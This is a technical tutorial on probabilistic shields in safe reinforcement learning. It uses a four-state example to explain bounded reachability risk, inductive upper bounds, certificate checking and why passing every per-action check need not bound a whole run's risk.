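# Upper bounds on the probability of reaching unsafe states in safe reinforcement learning

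## The probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. However, an agent often discovers that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit this danger during and after training.

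One family of methods uses a shield, a component that checks each action before it takes effect. The shield blocks or replaces an action when the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps exceeds a safety threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from two older approaches, adding a second cost function as a constraint and penalising unsafe actions in the reward, which discourages those actions but does not rule them out.

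How well a shield works depends on the accuracy of the probability it compares with the threshold. For many systems nobody can compute that probability exactly, so designers use an upper bound (an over-approximation), which is never lower than the true value. The bound makes sense only in relation to the exact probability, which takes a few lines of arithmetic to compute in a small enough example.

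### The model and the shield

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability distribution $P(s'\mid s,a)$ over next states $s'$. Some states are labelled unsafe, such as those in which a drone has hit a building. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) allows policies to choose at random and depend on the full history, because many learned policies do. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. The horizon is the number of future steps over which the risk is measured.

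Early shields aimed to keep the agent out of unsafe states altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead allowed a small probability of failure, because ruling out failure entirely restricts exploration and sometimes no policy can do it. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a drone that carries a package across a grid with buildings. The wind pushes the drone off course with probability 5%, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes in training, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with no shield. They also earned more than the agent with a threshold of zero, which had to fly all the way round the building. These numbers come from one toy grid and do not carry over to other settings.

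A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it fails, while a pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Both can use the same probability to decide which actions to allow.

A standard construction turns many richer rules into the rule "never enter an unsafe state". For example, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a shielding method for such richer rules, requires the submarine in the Atari game Seaquest to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Whether the submarine is about to break the rule depends on how long ago it picked up the diver, which the current game state may not record. An automaton with 31 states therefore runs alongside the game, reading each new state and tracking the deadline. Each pair (game state, automaton state) is a state of a larger MDP, the product MDP, and is unsafe once the automaton has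 registered a violation. The probability of obeying the rule is then exactly 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe pair, a theorem central to the tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). The construction requires every violation to show up after finitely many steps, in a pattern that a finite automaton can recognise. It does not work for "the drone eventually arrives", because no finite delay proves that the drone never will. The construction can also multiply the number of states by the size of the automaton.

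### Computing the risk backwards

Fix a memoryless policy $\pi$, and let $r^{\pi}_k(s)$ be the probability of entering an unsafe state within $k$ steps of state $s$, counting $s$ itself. This is the bounded reachability probability. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute it by a recursion which, written out for an MDP, is

$$
r^{\pi}_k(s)=\begin{cases}
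1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\
0 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe and } k=0,\\
\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; r^{\pi}_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Under the top line, a run that enters an unsafe state counts as a failure even if it later leaves that state. A safe state with no steps left has zero risk. In every other case, the risk is the average risk at the next state, with one fewer step left. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

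A shield judges actions, so it needs a version that starts with one. For a safe state $s$ and $k\ge 1$,

$$
r^{\pi}_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; r^{\pi}_{k-1}(s').
$$

The agent takes $a$ first, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and follows $\pi$ from there. The action uses up one of the $k$ steps.

In many systems, a small risk at every step makes failure certain given enough time. A shield with an infinite horizon would then block almost every action, so the probability is computed over only $k$ steps. Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon based on the length of the mission, the expected life of the battery, or the time a safety procedure requires.

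### A four-state example

Suppose an agent has to get from a state called Start to a state called Goal, and can end up in Edge or in Fall on the way. Fall is the only unsafe state. Goal and Fall are absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves them. The choices are these:

| State | Action | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | short | Goal 0.7, Edge 0.3 |
| Start | long | Start 0.9, Edge 0.1 |
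| Edge | recover | Start 0.8, Fall 0.2 |
| Edge | push on | Goal 0.5, Fall 0.5 |

The lowest risk the agent can achieve, $r^{\min}_k$, follows the same recursion with a minimum over actions in place of the average over the policy's choices.

With one step left, the risk at Start is 0 because no action there leads directly to Fall. At Edge, the better action is "recover", which has a risk of 0.2.

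With two steps left, an agent at Start falls with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if it chooses "short" and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if it chooses "long", so the minimum at Start is 0.02. The minimum at Edge remains 0.2, since an agent that gets back to Start has one step left and cannot fall during that step.

With three steps left, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is still 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if the agent takes "short", but is now 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038 if it takes "long". These are the three-step action values at Start under the safest continuation. A shield with threshold 0.05 allows "long" and blocks "short".

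Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives $r^{\max}_k$, the risk when every later choice is as bad as possible. At Edge, the worst action is "push on", with risk 0.5. At Start with two steps left, the worst action is "short", with risk 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With three steps left, it is "long", with risk 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.185.

| Steps left | Minimum at Start | Minimum at Edge | Maximum at Start | Maximum at Edge |
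|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.216 | 0.185 | 0.5 |
| no limit | 0.079 | 0.263 | 1 | 1 |

The last row needs a different calculation because there is no final step to work back from. Suppose the agent always takes "short" at Start and "recover" at Edge, and let $x$ and $y$ be the long-run risks at the two states. Then $x = 0.3y$ and $y = 0.2 + 0.8x$, which gives $y = 0.2/0.76 \approx 0.263$ and $x \approx 0.079$. Switching to "long" for one step would raise the risk at Start to about 0.097, and switching to "push on" would raise the risk at Edge to 0.5, so these values are the minima. In general, as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states, the long-run minimum is the smallest solution of the one-step equation. The equation can have other solutions. At Goal, which leads only to itself, it reduces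 to "risk equals risk", so even a risk of 1 satisfies it, although the true risk there is 0.

The safest action at Start depends on the horizon. For up to four steps it is "long", which usually keeps the agent at Start while the steps run out. From five steps on it is "short", because an agent that stays at Start repeatedly faces a 10% chance of moving to Edge. An agent that always takes "long" and "recover" never reaches Goal and falls with probability 1, even though each is the safest action available over three steps.

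### Safest, fixed and worst continuation

Between the minimum and the maximum lies the risk under whatever policy the agent actually follows. If it tosses a fair coin at every choice, as an untrained agent might, its three-step risk at Start is about 0.10. If it always takes "long" and "push on", the risk is 0.095. The order never changes:

$$
r^{\min}_k(s)\;\le\; r^{\pi}_k(s)\;\le\; r^{\max}_k(s).
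$$

No policy that always takes the same action in a given state reaches the maximum probability of 0.185. The worst policy takes "long" with three steps left and "short" with two, so its choice must depend on how many steps remain.

Papers on shielding differ in which of these quantities they compare with the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues use the minimum, so an action passes if some way of acting after it would keep the risk low enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent condition, that the highest achievable probability of staying safe for $h$ steps must be at least 1 minus the threshold. This is the most permissive choice, and it does not guarantee that the agent will act in the way that keeps the risk low. For example, "long" passes at 0.038, but an unshielded agent could then choose "short" and "push on",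 and the risk of that whole plan is 0.185. Even when the shield is applied at every step, its separate checks may not limit the risk over a whole run.

Goodall and Belardinelli use a fixed policy instead. They train a backup policy solely for safety and compute the risk of the proposed action if the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. This risk is never lower than the minimum, so the check is at least as strict, and the system can actually carry out the continuation that the check assumes. As the backup policy improves, its risk falls towards the minimum and the shield permits more actions.

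The maximum is the right quantity when the agent does not control the choices. Bacci and Parker verify a trained neural controller by grouping the system's infinitely many states into finitely many regions. Their analysis does not track which exact state within a region the system is in, so it models this uncertainty as a choice. Nothing guarantees that the choice will be favorable, so they take the worst case.

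Because of this ordering, an upper bound on the maximum risk is also an upper bound on the risk of any particular policy, and an upper bound on one policy's risk is also an upper bound on the minimum. The reverse does not hold. For example, 0.04 is a valid upper bound on the minimum at Start, but not on the risk of the coin-tossing agent, which is about 0.10.

### Why the exact number is usually out of reach

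The calculations above assumed known transition probabilities, which are usually unavailable in reinforcement learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore starts from an unknown MDP and builds its shield from a learned model with a stated confidence. Treating observed frequencies as the true probabilities can make an unsafe action look safe. If the agent tries "short" ten times and the true probability of landing on Edge is 0.3, it lands there two or fewer times in about 38% of such experiments. In those cases, the estimated risk of "short" over three steps is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which falls below a threshold of 0.05 although the true risk is 0.06.

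Even a perfectly specified model may have too many states. In Pac-Man every coin is either still there or already eaten, so each coin doubles the number of states. Jansen and colleagues dropped everything that affects only the reward, which made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller in their experiments. Könighofer and colleagues write that current shielding methods can handle up to billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

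When states include continuous quantities such as position and speed, a region of starting states contains infinitely many states. Bacci and Parker note that, in their setting, the *k*-step risk from a single starting state is a finite calculation because each step has finitely many outcomes. Repeating it for every state in a region would take infinitely many calculations, so they instead compute one bound on the risk that holds for the whole region.

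Stopping a computation early for lack of time can also make the estimated risk too low. Value iteration, the textbook method for computing long-run risk, sets the risk of every safe state to 0 and applies the one-step update repeatedly. In the example, the value at Start goes 0, 0.02, 0.038, 0.056, 0.069 and rises towards 0.079. After three rounds it is 0.038, which would pass a threshold of 0.05 even though the true long-run minimum exceeds that threshold.

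Underestimating risk has very different consequences from overestimating it. A shield with threshold 0.05 admits the action "short" if a three-step estimate puts its risk at 0.045, even though the true risk is 0.06. If the estimate puts the risk of "long" at 0.055, the shield refuses an acceptable action, leaving the agent with fewer choices and perhaps less reward. If the shield refuses both actions, it needs a fallback, typically the safest action it can find.

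This asymmetry depends on comparing risk against a fixed threshold. The original shield of Jansen and colleagues was relative: it admitted an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, was no greater than the lowest risk among the available actions. With the three-step values and $\delta = 0.7$, "short" fails, since 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 is more than 0.038. If "long" is overestimated at 0.045 and "short" is exact, the lowest risk appears to be 0.045 and "short" passes. Under a relative rule, an overestimate can therefore also admit a dangerous action, so an upper bound protects reliably only when the threshold does not depend on the risk estimates.

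## The conditions a valid upper bound must meet

Suppose nobody can compute the true risk, so a shield instead uses a function $x$ that gives each state $s$ a number $x(s)$ between 0 and 1. Comparing $x(s)$ with the threshold protects the agent only if $x$ is never below the true risk. That risk depends on how the agent continues and on how many steps count, so $x$ must bound the risk for the right choice of both. Nobody can directly verify that $x$ is an upper bound while the true risk is unknown. However, $x$ is guaranteed to be one if it equals 1 at every unsafe state and a one-step update doesn't increase any of its values, and a program can check both properties.

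### Dominance at every state

A bound dominates the true risk $r$ if $x(s)\ge r(s)$ at every state where the shield uses it. Exceeding the true risk on average is not enough. The mistaken three-step estimates from the previous section, 0.045 for "short" and 0.055 for "long", average 0.05, slightly above the true average of 0.049. But both lead to the wrong decision at a threshold of 0.05. A small average error, which most learning algorithms are designed to achieve, therefore does not make an estimate an upper bound.

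A designer with no good estimate for some part of the state space can set $x$ to 1 there, and the bound stays valid because no probability exceeds 1. The shield then treats those states as if failure were certain, which gives the agent less freedom.

A bound on states also provides a bound on actions:

$$
x(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s').
$$

If $x$ is at least as large as the risk at every possible next state, then $x(s,a)$ is at least as large as the risk of the action, because both are averages over the next states with the same weights. For example, with bounds of 0.09 at Start and 0.28 at Edge, "short" has a bound of 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084 and "long" has a bound of 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.109.

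### The right continuation

At Start, the long-run minimum risk is about 0.079, so 0.09 is a valid upper bound on it. This bound guarantees only that some continuation has a risk of at most 0.09. An agent that tosses a coin at every choice eventually falls with a probability of about 0.15. Whether the agent follows the safer continuation depends on the rest of the system, such as a backup policy.

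A bound on the maximum probability holds whatever the agent does next. Batz, Junges and colleagues (2020) use the maximum in *PrIC3* to prove that a system stays within its threshold whichever choices are made. But the maximum can be so high that no valid bound is informative. At Start, the maximum over three steps is 0.185, so a bound of 0.19 is valid and informative. Over the long run, the maximum is 1, so no smaller bound is valid.

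The minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching an unsafe state are easy to confuse. The definitions and theorems in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* concern the minimum, but its printed algorithm specifies a bound on the maximum. Anyone who implemented that line literally would get a bound of 1 at Start in the example and could not build the shield for any threshold below 1.

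### The right horizon

The risk of reaching an unsafe state never falls as the horizon grows, because a run that reaches one within three steps has also reached it within ten. In a finite model, the risk rises towards the long-run risk. An upper bound on the long-run risk therefore also holds for every shorter horizon.

A bound that is valid over a few steps may fail over a longer horizon. At Start, 0.04 is a valid bound on the minimum risk over three steps, which is 0.038. It fails at four steps, where the minimum is 0.056, and the long-run minimum is almost twice the bound. A long-run bound, however, can be needlessly strict for a short mission. With a threshold of 0.05, it would rule out a three-step mission from Start, even though the agent can keep its risk over those steps to 0.038.

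### Inductiveness

The test that a program can run uses the Bellman operator $\mathcal B$, which updates every state's value from the values of its possible next states:

$$
(\mathcal B x)(s)=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\
\min_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s') & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

A bound is inductive if $(\mathcal B x)(s)\le x(s)$ at every state. This means every safe state must have at least one action whose bound is no higher than the state's own bound, and every unsafe state must have a bound of 1.

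The bound that assigns 0.09 to Start, 0.28 to Edge, 0 to Goal and 1 to Fall meets the conditions. At Start, "short" gives 0.084, which is below 0.09. At Edge, "recover" gives 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.272, which is below 0.28. Goal leads only to itself, so its value stays at 0.

The proof that an inductive bound is at least the true minimum risk at every state depends on the monotonicity of $\mathcal B$. If $x\le y$ at every state, then $\mathcal B x\le\mathcal B y$ at every state, because raising the values of the next states cannot lower a weighted average or the smallest of several averages.

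Let $r_0$ be the zero-step risk, which is 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and let $r_{k+1}=\mathcal B r_k$. This is the recursion for the minimum risk from the previous section. Since $x$ is 1 at unsafe states and never negative, $r_0\le x$. Now suppose that $r_k\le x$ for some $k$. Then

$$
r_{k+1}=\mathcal B r_k\;\le\;\mathcal B x\;\le\;x .
$$

The first inequality is monotonicity and the second is inductiveness. By induction, $x$ is at least the $k$-step minimum risk for every $k$.

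The long-run case follows by letting $k$ grow. The values $r_k(s)$ never decrease and never exceed 1, so they approach a limit $r_\infty$, and $r_\infty\le x$. Another update does not change this limit, so it is a fixed point of $\mathcal B$, meaning $\mathcal B r_\infty=r_\infty$. Any other fixed point $y$ satisfies $\mathcal B y\le y$, so the same argument gives $r_\infty\le y$. The limit is therefore the least fixed point of $\mathcal B$, which in a finite MDP is the long-run minimum risk.

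*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) derives this result from the Knaster–Tarski theorem on monotone operators. The argument also works if the minimum in $\mathcal B$ is replaced by a maximum or by the average over a fixed policy's choices, and each version bounds the corresponding risk. Batz and colleagues use the version with the maximum and call it Park's lemma.

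Every other solution of $\mathcal B x=x$, such as one that assigns Goal a risk of 1, is also inductive and therefore a valid upper bound.

### Why unsafe states need the value 1

Without the top line of $\mathcal B$, a check that only compares averages can accept a bound that is too low. For example, halving every value of the passing bound gives 0.045 at Start, 0.14 at Edge, 0 at Goal and 0.5 at Fall. At Start, "short" gives 0.042, which is below 0.045. At Edge, "recover" gives 0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.136, which is below 0.14. The halved bound therefore passes, although its value at Start is below the true minimum of 0.079.

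If a bound meets the averaging condition, so does any fraction of it, even 0 at every state, because an average shrinks in proportion to the numbers averaged. Requiring the value 1 at Fall prevents this scaling.

Papers differ in how they make the bound equal 1 at unsafe states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes this value into the operator. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* leaves it out of the operator but requires dominance separately, which forces the same value.

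### The finite-horizon form

With a fixed number of steps, the bound can differ for each number of steps left. Let $U_k$ be the bound for $k$ steps. It is enough that $U_0$ equals 1 at unsafe states and is nowhere negative, and that

$$
U_{k+1}\;\ge\;\mathcal B\,U_k\qquad\text{for every } k.
$$

If $U_k\ge r_k$, then $U_{k+1}\ge\mathcal B U_k\ge\mathcal B r_k=r_{k+1}$, so each $U_k$ bounds the $k$-step risk. Batz and colleagues maintain such a sequence for the maximum risk. They also show that if two consecutive bounds are equal, they bound the long-run risk, because $U_{k+1}\ge\mathcal B U_k$ then becomes $\mathcal B U_k\le U_k$.

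The example shows this happening. Start from the zero-step risk, apply $\mathcal B$ repeatedly, and round every result up to two decimals:

| Steps left | Bound at Start | Bound at Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The last two rows agree, so 0.09 and 0.28 bound the risk over any number of steps. The three-step row is valid only up to three steps. Applying $\mathcal B$ to it gives 0.058 at Start, which exceeds 0.04, so it fails the long-run test.

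### Valid bounds that are not inductive

A bound can be dominant without being inductive. For example, suppose the bound is 0.08 at Start and 0.30 at Edge, with 0 at Goal and 1 at Fall as before. Both numbers exceed the true long-run minima of 0.079 and 0.263. But at Start, "short" has a bound of 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 and "long" has a bound of 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.102. The bound is not inductive because no action at Start has a bound of 0.08 or less.

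This causes trouble for shields that keep a violation budget, which is the probability of failure still allowed for the rest of the run. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the budget at a state $s$ can be any number from $x(s)$ to 1. When the agent acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each next state $s'$ must receive at least $x(s')$, and the average must not exceed the current budget. An agent at Start with a budget of 0.08 needs at least 0.09 for "short" and 0.102 for "long". Choosing randomly between them requires a budget between those two values, so the agent has no permitted choice. The true risk of "short" followed by safe behaviour is only 0.079, so the budget was large enough and the bound caused the deadlock.

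This cannot happen with an inductive bound. The agent can give each next state a budget of exactly $x(s')$ and choose the action with the lowest bound. This uses $(\mathcal B x)(s)$, which is at most $x(s)$ and therefore within the budget. For example, with bounds of 0.09 and 0.28, an agent with a budget of 0.09 can always take "short", which uses 0.084. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a shield realizable if the agent always has a permitted way to continue, and proves that inductiveness is sufficient for realizability.

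Without such a guarantee, a shield needs a fallback. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permits only actions within a fixed margin $\kappa$ of the safest one available. The agent can still act, but the threshold no longer limits its risk at that state.

A bound that is valid but not inductive can also lead an agent to a disastrous policy. Suppose the bound is 0.08 at Start and 0.40 at Edge. Neither value is below the true probability, so the bound is still valid. "Short" now has a bound of 0.12 and "long" has a bound of 0.112, so an agent that always picks the action with the lowest bound takes "long" at Start and "recover" at Edge. This is the policy that is certain to fall in the long run, even though 0.08 is a valid bound at Start.

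If an upper bound on the minimum risk is inductive, the policy that always picks the action with the lowest bound has a risk no higher than the bound. For that policy, the average over its choices equals the minimum over actions, so the bound passes the inductive test for that policy too.

Raising a bound at individual states as a precaution can make it fail. With 0.08 at Start and 0.265 at Edge, the bound is inductive: "short" gives 0.0795 and "recover" gives 0.264. Raising only the value at Edge to 0.30 produces the deadlock above. Chatterjee and colleagues also warn about raising individual values. Adding the same margin at every state and capping the results at 1 keeps the bound inductive, because each average rises by at most the margin, while the value it must not exceed either rises by the full margin or reaches 1.

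### Combining two bounds

If a designer has several inductive bounds for the same system, taking the smallest value at each state gives another inductive bound. For two bounds $x$ and $y$, let $z(s)=\min(x(s),y(s))$. Since $z\le x$, monotonicity gives $\mathcal B z\le\mathcal B x\le x$, and in the same way $\mathcal B z\le y$. Hence $\mathcal B z\le z$.

In the example, 0.09 at Start and 0.30 at Edge form an inductive bound, as do 0.10 and 0.28. Taking the smaller value at each state gives 0.09 and 0.28, the bound used throughout this section. Combining bounds this way never gives a worse result than any of them alone. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, taking the smallest value at each state over all inductive bounds gives the exact risk.

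### Checking a bound independently

A program can check whether a bound is inductive using only the model and the bound's values, however those values were obtained. At each state, it computes the bound's average over the next states for each action, takes the smallest average and compares it with the bound. In Batz and colleagues' method, a heuristic proposes the probabilities. A poor heuristic can stop the method from finding a proof but cannot make it accept a false one.

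Verification software can contain ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors or faulty external libraries, so Chatterjee and colleagues attach a certificate to each result. For an upper bound on a reachability probability, the certificate is an inductive $x$. They proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, that such a certificate guarantees the bound, and generated a verified checker from the proof.

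Certifying a lower bound takes more than checking $x\le\mathcal B x$, because the constant function 1 satisfies this inequality in every model and is usually far above the true risk. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second function that tracks distances to the target states. A shield needs only an upper bound, so the simpler certificate is enough.

The check uses exact fractions because rounding can make an inductive bound non-inductive. In the example, the exact minima are 3/38 at Start and 5/19 at Edge. Rounding both up to three decimals gives 0.079 and 0.264, which are still valid bounds. But the bound for "Short" is then 0.3 × 0.264 = 0.0792, which is more than 0.079, so the test fails. Chatterjee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when a standard algorithm with ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many invalid certificates. Controlled rounding and a smoother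 update reduced the number of failures.

Two algorithms, one exact and one approximate, were used to solve and certify 396 of 447 benchmark problems, which covered both reachability and expected rewards. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Producing the certificates was harder and usually timed out above ten million states. The step that builds the MDP from a higher-level description was not verified, so a mistake there would result in a correctly proved bound for the wrong model.

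### Valid and useful bounds

A useful bound must also be close to the true probability. The constant 1 satisfies every condition above for any model, continuation and horizon, but a shield that relies on it blocks every action at any threshold below 1.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures closeness with a number $\varepsilon$. Let $r^{\min}(s)$ be the long-run minimum risk. An inductive $\varepsilon$-upper bound is a function $x$ from states to numbers between 0 and 1 such that, at every state,

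$$
0\le x(s)-r^{\min}(s)\le\varepsilon
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
(\mathcal B x)(s)\le x(s).
$$

With 0.09 at Start and 0.28 at Edge, the gaps are about 0.011 and 0.017, so $\varepsilon$ can be 0.017. For the constant 1, $\varepsilon$ has to be 1, because the true risk at Goal is 0.

The shield must also meet a feasibility condition, $x(s_0)\le p$, where $s_0$ is the agent's initial state and $p$ is the threshold. With $p=0.085$, the bound of 0.09 at Start fails this condition. The tighter bound, with 0.08 at Start and 0.265 at Edge, meets it, so the first bound failed only because it was too loose. With $p=0.05$, no valid long-run bound can meet the condition, because even the safest policy has a risk of 0.079. A designer then has to accept a higher threshold, shorten the horizon or change the system.

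A loose bound can also cost reward by excluding policies that are actually safe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits this loss. Let $g$ be the largest gap between $x$ and the exact risk, and suppose that the total reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$. If $x(s_0)<p$, then for a known finite model the best policy under the shield falls short of the best safe policy by at most

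$$
2B\cdot\frac{g}{g+p-x(s_0)} .
$$

At a threshold of 0.10, the bound with values 0.09 and 0.28 gives a possible loss of about $1.25B$, which is a very weak guarantee because no two policies can differ by more than $2B$. With values 0.08 and 0.265, the possible loss is about $0.17B$. The actual loss may be much smaller. Under the formula, a gap matters most when the bound at the starting state is already close to the threshold.

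### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

When the transition probabilities are estimated from data, an unrepresentative sample can make the upper bound lower than the true probability. The guarantee therefore has a confidence level, which is the probability over the random data that the bound is valid.

The confidence must apply jointly to all the states and actions the shield uses. If each of 100 states has a bound that is valid with probability 95%, up to five of the bounds are wrong on average. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by limiting the chance of error in each of $\psi$ estimated transition probabilities to at most $\tau$, so that all the estimates are correct together with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$. The four-state example lists eight transitions from Start and Edge, so an overall confidence of 95% allows each an error chance of at most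 0.05/8, or about 0.6%. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the paper counts every combination of state, action and next state. Four states and two actions give 32 combinations, which lowers the limit for each to about 0.16%.

A program can still check inductiveness exactly, using a worst-case version of $\mathcal B$ that covers every model consistent with the estimates. The only statistical uncertainty is whether the true model is among them.

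The confidence level and the safety threshold are separate numbers. With a confidence of 95% and a threshold of 0.01, at least 95% of possible data sets lead to a shield that keeps the risk of a run at or below 1%. The remaining data sets carry no guarantee, and the same faulty bound affects every run until someone replaces it. Together, these two sources of failure could make the risk of a run as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Better data would reduce this figure, but a lower threshold would barely change it.

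## What a threshold check certifies, for one action and for a whole run

The simplest way to use an upper bound is to check one action at a time. Let $\lambda$ be the safety threshold and $x(s,a)$ the upper bound for action $a$ in state $s$. The shield allows the action if $x(s,a)\le\lambda$. If the bound is valid over $k$ steps, then

$$
r_k(s,a)\;\le\;x(s,a)\;\le\;\lambda ,
$$

so the risk of the action is at most $\lambda$.

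This claim covers only the next $k$ steps and holds only for the continuation that the bound covers. It applies from the agent's current state onward and excludes the risk the agent ran to get there. An action that fails the check may still have a risk below $\lambda$.

If the first action of a run passes a check that uses a long-run bound on the maximum risk, the risk of the whole run is at most $\lambda$, because the bound covers every continuation. Jansen and colleagues considered using the maximum but warned that it might make the shield too restrictive. In the four-state example, a shield that uses the maximum blocks every action at a threshold of 0.05, since the maximum three-step risk is 0.15 after "short" and 0.185 after "long". The checks below use the minimum risk unless stated otherwise.

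### Absolute and relative thresholds

The check above uses an absolute threshold, which is the same in every state. The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues instead sets the limit in each state to the lowest risk available there divided by $\delta$. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, gives an example in which $\delta = 1/2$ and the safest policy has a risk of 10%, so an action with a risk of 20% passes.

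Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because in some states every action is dangerous, and the agent must still act. The safest action always meets a threshold set relative to it, so the agent always has at least one permitted action and the shield never removes the safest policy.

The relative rule allows more risk in states where even the safest action is dangerous. At Edge with three steps left, "recover" has a risk of 0.216 and "push on" has a risk of 0.5. With $\delta = 0.4$, "push on" passes because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is below 0.216. But in a state where the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks any action with a risk above zero, even one in a million.

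Heck and colleagues prove that both mistakes can occur for every $\delta$ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a whole run may fail with probability at most 0.10, and $\delta = 0.5$. If the first state offers one action with a risk of 0.10 and another with a risk of 0.14, the shield allows both, although nothing the agent does after the second action can bring the run's risk down to 0.10. If the risks are 0 and 0.10 instead, the shield blocks the second action, although no policy in that model exceeds the limit.

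### When no action passes

An absolute threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action, which is called deadlock. At Edge, with a threshold of 0.05 and three steps left, both actions fail the check, so the shield needs a fallback. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) falls back to the safest action, which at Edge is "recover". The looser fallback described earlier permits every action within a margin $\kappa$ of the safest. With $\kappa = 0.1$ it permits only "recover", and with $\kappa = 0.3$ it also permits "push on".

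The threshold does not limit the risk of a fallback action. "Recover" is the best choice at Edge, but its risk is more than four times the threshold. If the shield has only upper bounds, the fallback may not be the safest action. Suppose the bound for "long" at Start is a loose 0.07 and the bound for "short" is exact at 0.06. Both fail the check, so the shield falls back to "short", although "long" has a true risk of only 0.038.

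Agents can reach such states through actions that passed the check. A check with a short horizon doesn't count dangers beyond it, and by the time they come within range there may be no safe way out. Könighofer and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between two neighbouring decisions.

The Pac-Man experiments of Jansen and colleagues show the effect. Their shield looked ten steps ahead, and they measured how often the agent won during 300 training games:

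| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps of warning were too few to keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. The mazes were also larger, so the number of ghosts may not explain the whole decline.

### Passing every check does not bound the run

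Suppose a shield with a three-step horizon and a threshold of 0.05 checks every action in the four-state example. As before, it allows "long" and blocks "short" at Start. At Edge, it falls back to "recover". The agent therefore has no choice but to follow the policy that never reaches Goal, taking "long" at Start and "recover" at Edge throughout the run.

| Steps taken from Start | Probability of having fallen |
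|---|---|
| 3 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| no limit | 1 |

Each check is correct on its own. Whenever the agent is at Start, its probability of falling within the next three steps is 0.038. But the three-step window restarts with every move, and no check limits how many times the agent may run this risk.

A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem by itself. With the long-run minimum risk and a threshold of 0.10, "short" now has a risk of 0.079 and "long" 0.097, so both pass. An agent that prefers "long" can take it every time and again falls with probability 1. The risk of "long" is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, which means taking "short". But at the next step the agent takes "long" again, and the shield approves it on the same assumption.

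Each use of "long" raises the run's risk by about 0.018, weighted by the probability that the run gets that far, and the shield doesn't add up these amounts. With a threshold of 0.09, the shield would block "long", and the run would have a risk of 0.079. A per-action check can therefore keep a run's risk within the threshold in a particular model, but passing the checks doesn't prove that the run's risk is within the threshold.

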